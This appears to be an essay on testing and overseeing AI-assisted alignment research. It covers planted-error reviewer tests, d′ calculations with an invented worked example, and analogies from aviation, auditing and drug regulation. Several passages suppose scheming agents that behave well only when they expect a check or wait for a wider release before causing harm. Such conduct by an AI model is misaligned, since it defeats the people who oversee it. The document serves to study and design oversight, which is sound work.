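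Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in research papers. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported sending 607 BMJ reviewers papers that each contained nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper. Some then received training, but it had little effect, and the average on the third paper was only 3.0. So planted errors can reveal a weakness in reviewing, but fixing it may be much harder.

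Mitchell and colleagues suggest using planted errors continuously with AI agents. A reviewer who missed one would take a break, move to other work or get more training. The paper lists this among methods that amount to workplace surveillance, and warns that managers could reuse the data to rate staff. It also warns that any such measure can become a target. A reviewer who learns what planted errors usually look like may hunt for those and read everything else less carefully.

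In research, a colleague might also rely on a study before anyone removes the planted mistake, so it is safer to plant mistakes in finished projects than in live ones.

### Separating the reviewer from the checker

A reviewer who finds most planted errors with an AI checker may have found them through skill or because the checker pointed them out. Gan and Gan's method separates the two. The laboratory tests people with and without the checker on new cases that independent judges have already classified as sound or faulty. For each condition, it calculates d′, which measures how well someone distinguishes faulty work from sound work.

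In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of d′ from independent sources add up, so subtraction gives each part:

- what the checker adds = d′² with the checker − d′² without it
- what expertise adds = d′² without the checker − d′² of people without the relevant training

The laboratory also scores the checker alone on the same cases to see how much it could have added. If the checker adds less than that, either it and the reviewers tend to catch the same problems, or the reviewers aren't making full use of it, perhaps because they defer to it. Part of the gap may also be an artefact if the checker gives only a pass or a fail, since a graded score contains more information.

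These tests need many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 clean cases give a standard error of about 0.25 in d′. For reviewers who catch half the errors and wrongly flag 5% of clean cases, d′ is 1.645, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 2.1. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.16. The smaller test can distinguish these reviewers from a group that catches 90% of errors, but it can't detect the skill they lose in one period of Gan and Gan's simulation.

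### A worked version for alignment reviewers

Suppose a laboratory collects the papers, code, data and transcripts from 100 finished alignment projects whose main results other teams have reproduced. A separate team checks each project again and prepares a second version with one serious flaw. In one project, it moves test questions into the training data. In another, it swaps in a scoring model that counts hedged lies as honest. The flaw can also be an omission. If a project included a trial on a model trained to deceive, the team deletes the trial and every mention of it.

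Twenty reviewers each examine 20 projects, ten with an AI assistant and ten without. Nobody sees both versions of the same project. Half the projects in each set of ten are flawed, which gives 100 reviews of flawed work and 100 of sound work in each condition. At four hours per review, the test takes each reviewer two weeks. Twenty newcomers each review ten projects without AI, and the assistant judges all 200 versions alone. The results here are invented.

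| Who judged the projects | Flawed projects flagged, of 100 | Sound projects flagged, of 100 | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers without AI | 40 | 25 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Reviewers without AI | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| Reviewers with AI | 85 | 15 | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| AI assistant alone | 93 | 7 | 2.95 | 8.71 |

Expertise adds 1.02 and the assistant adds 3.10, although it could have added 8.71. The reviewers with AI did worse than the assistant alone, so they must have overruled or overlooked some of its correct advice. If they had matched its score exactly, that would suggest they were copying its verdicts.

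Someone has to examine every complaint about a supposedly sound project, because the reviewer may have found a real flaw that everyone else missed. The physicists who set problems for GPT-6 Astra found several of their own mistakes this way.

Repeating the test a year later on new projects would detect only a large decline. If the reviewers without AI then flagged 50 of the flawed projects instead of 60, their d′ would drop by 0.25, but the standard error of that drop is about 0.27, so it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a decline of this size, the laboratory would need about nine times as many unaided reviews, or 1,800 each year. A single laboratory is unlikely to pay for that, but several could share projects and pool the results, as hospitals do in clinical trials.

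### Errors nobody has thought to plant

The most serious gap in this test is that it covers only flaws the planting team could imagine. If that team and the reviewers share a false assumption about how models behave, nobody will plant an error that exposes it, and the reviewers can get a perfect score while still holding that assumption. The assistant's high score has the same limitation, so its skill at finding leaked test questions is not a good reason to let it approve research alone.

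The test also treats each project separately, so it would not detect mistakes in combining many studies into one safety assessment. It uses projects with confirmed results, but the hardest judgements concern results that nobody can confirm yet.

Real mistakes can fill part of the gap because no one has to invent them. A laboratory could include old studies that looked sound when published but later proved wrong. To widen the range further, Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them with the help of other agents. This would produce a catalogue of the errors that escape detection. An agent may introduce mistakes that no person would, but only ones it is able to generate.

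### Research whose outcome is already known

Bowkis and colleagues also look for hard judgements that have a known answer. One source is research that scientists finished after the date a model's training data ends. The experimenters would give an agent the notes, meeting records and code from the middle of such a project, ask it to continue, and compare its work with what the scientists achieved. They could also have non-experts solve the same problems with help from agents, and vary how the team divides and reviews the work to see which arrangement most often reaches the correct result. Errors would arise naturally, so the experimenters would not have to think of them in advance.

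The agents must have no access to the web, where they could look up the result. Suitable projects are scarce for a new model, because little research is newer than its training data. Bowkis and colleagues note that an older model would leave more projects to choose from, but it is weaker, and methods that work for checking its research may not work for its successors. The published result may also be wrong.

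The other source is work that experts can judge and novices can't, as in the test described earlier, which compares the verdicts of non-specialists who have AI help with those of specialists. The non-specialists stand in for experts in a future where the agents know more than anyone. This is a reasonable substitute, but many people have already gone from novice to expert, and help that lets a novice judge as well as an expert may not let an expert judge work beyond what any person knows.

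For the problem of combining evidence, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents predict sets of related events. Once the events happen, the experimenters can see whether an agent allowed for the connections between them.

### Stated operating limits

Test pilots could establish a crosswind limit for automatic landing because a good landing is easy to recognise (premise 3). The crew can apply the limit because an instrument measures the wind.

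A research version would state which kinds of work people may accept from an agent without a full check, and give the evidence for each. For example, Chen and colleagues tested their agents' training methods on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. A laboratory could forbid its staff to rely on these methods for models beyond that size until someone retests the methods.

Pilots can measure wind, but researchers have no comparable instrument for measuring how far a new model differs from the old ones. Size is a crude measure, since a model of the same size with different training might differ more than a larger one. Gan and Gan propose regularly testing an AI checker on current work, which would help but would not measure how well the checker catches errors absent from the test cases.

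Some limits can be set without knowing where the AI fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend stating what an agent may not do without approval. A laboratory could let agents gather evidence about a new model but forbid them to approve its release or change the test it has to pass. This keeps the decision with people, though it doesn't help them make it better.

### Independent accident investigation

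The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes in the United States. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes the safety rules, so it can criticise those rules freely. Under international standards, investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. The manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best, help the board, but it writes the conclusions itself. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations.

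Accident investigation does not need premise 2, because investigators start after the accident and have time to think. It depends on people noticing the accident and on records that the failed system could not alter. The flawed honesty test caused no crash, so a research version would have to define in writing what counts as an accident. A laboratory could open an investigation whenever it withdraws a safety finding or learns that a monitor missed something serious. Investigators would then need the full transcripts, and a record of which studies relied on which tests so they could tell which conclusions to withdraw.

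Something like independent crash investigation has begun with METR's separate inquiry into the 2026 incidents at Anthropic. The inquiry adds real independence, but METR had access because the company agreed to it, whereas crash investigators don't need the airline's permission.

### Auditors and drug regulators

Pilots and doctors mostly assume that their equipment has no interest in misleading them. Financial auditors and drug regulators can't assume this about the companies they check, so auditing and drug regulation are better analogies where premise 4 fails.

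Auditors check a company's reported cash with its bank, count stock in warehouses, and trace a selection of transactions back to the original documents. The equivalent in research would be to take transcripts from a logging system that the agents can't change, and to rerun a random sample of experiments without the agents being able to predict which ones. This might catch a scheming agent that behaves well only when it expects a check.

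Financial auditing is weakened by the fact that the company usually pays its own auditor. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from it for consulting and other services as for the audit. The following year Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made the lead partner rotate off after five years, and set up a board to inspect audit firms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar separation for AI, so that nobody who oversees an agent benefits when its output passes.

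Pollution auditing provides good evidence for this separation. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described a two-year randomised trial of a different system. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

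The trial changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each one helped. The repeat measurements worked because a chimney has a true level of pollution that a second team can measure. An AI company could already assign reviewers at random and pay them from a shared fund. It could check their verdicts on bugs and statistics by repeating the work, but it could not check a verdict that a more capable model is safe this way, because there is nothing to measure a second time.

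Drug regulation has a useful rule that companies, which test their own drugs, must state in advance what a trial will measure. The US regulator's statisticians can also reanalyse the data on individual patients. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, funded by a US government institute. A significant benefit on the main outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome before they started. Registration probably explains part of the change, because it makes it harder to pick a flattering outcome afterwards. But ordinary treatment had also improved over the years, which left new treatments less room to do better, and the study can't show how much each factor contributed.

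Before a release, a laboratory could likewise write down which tests it will run and which results would stop the release, and keep the list where agents can't edit it. This would make it harder to run a hundred studies and report only the ten that look good. The regulator's files exposed this kind of selective reporting in the antidepressant trials. The safeguard would suit the final tests of a finished model better than exploratory research, where it is often right to change the question.

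Regulators also have new drugs tested in stages, usually on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds of patients, then thousands, and doctors go on reporting side effects after approval. AI companies can release a model in stages too, and they would learn a lot about ordinary faults from the early ones. But a scheming model might recognise an early stage and wait for a wider release before causing harm, which a drug can't do.
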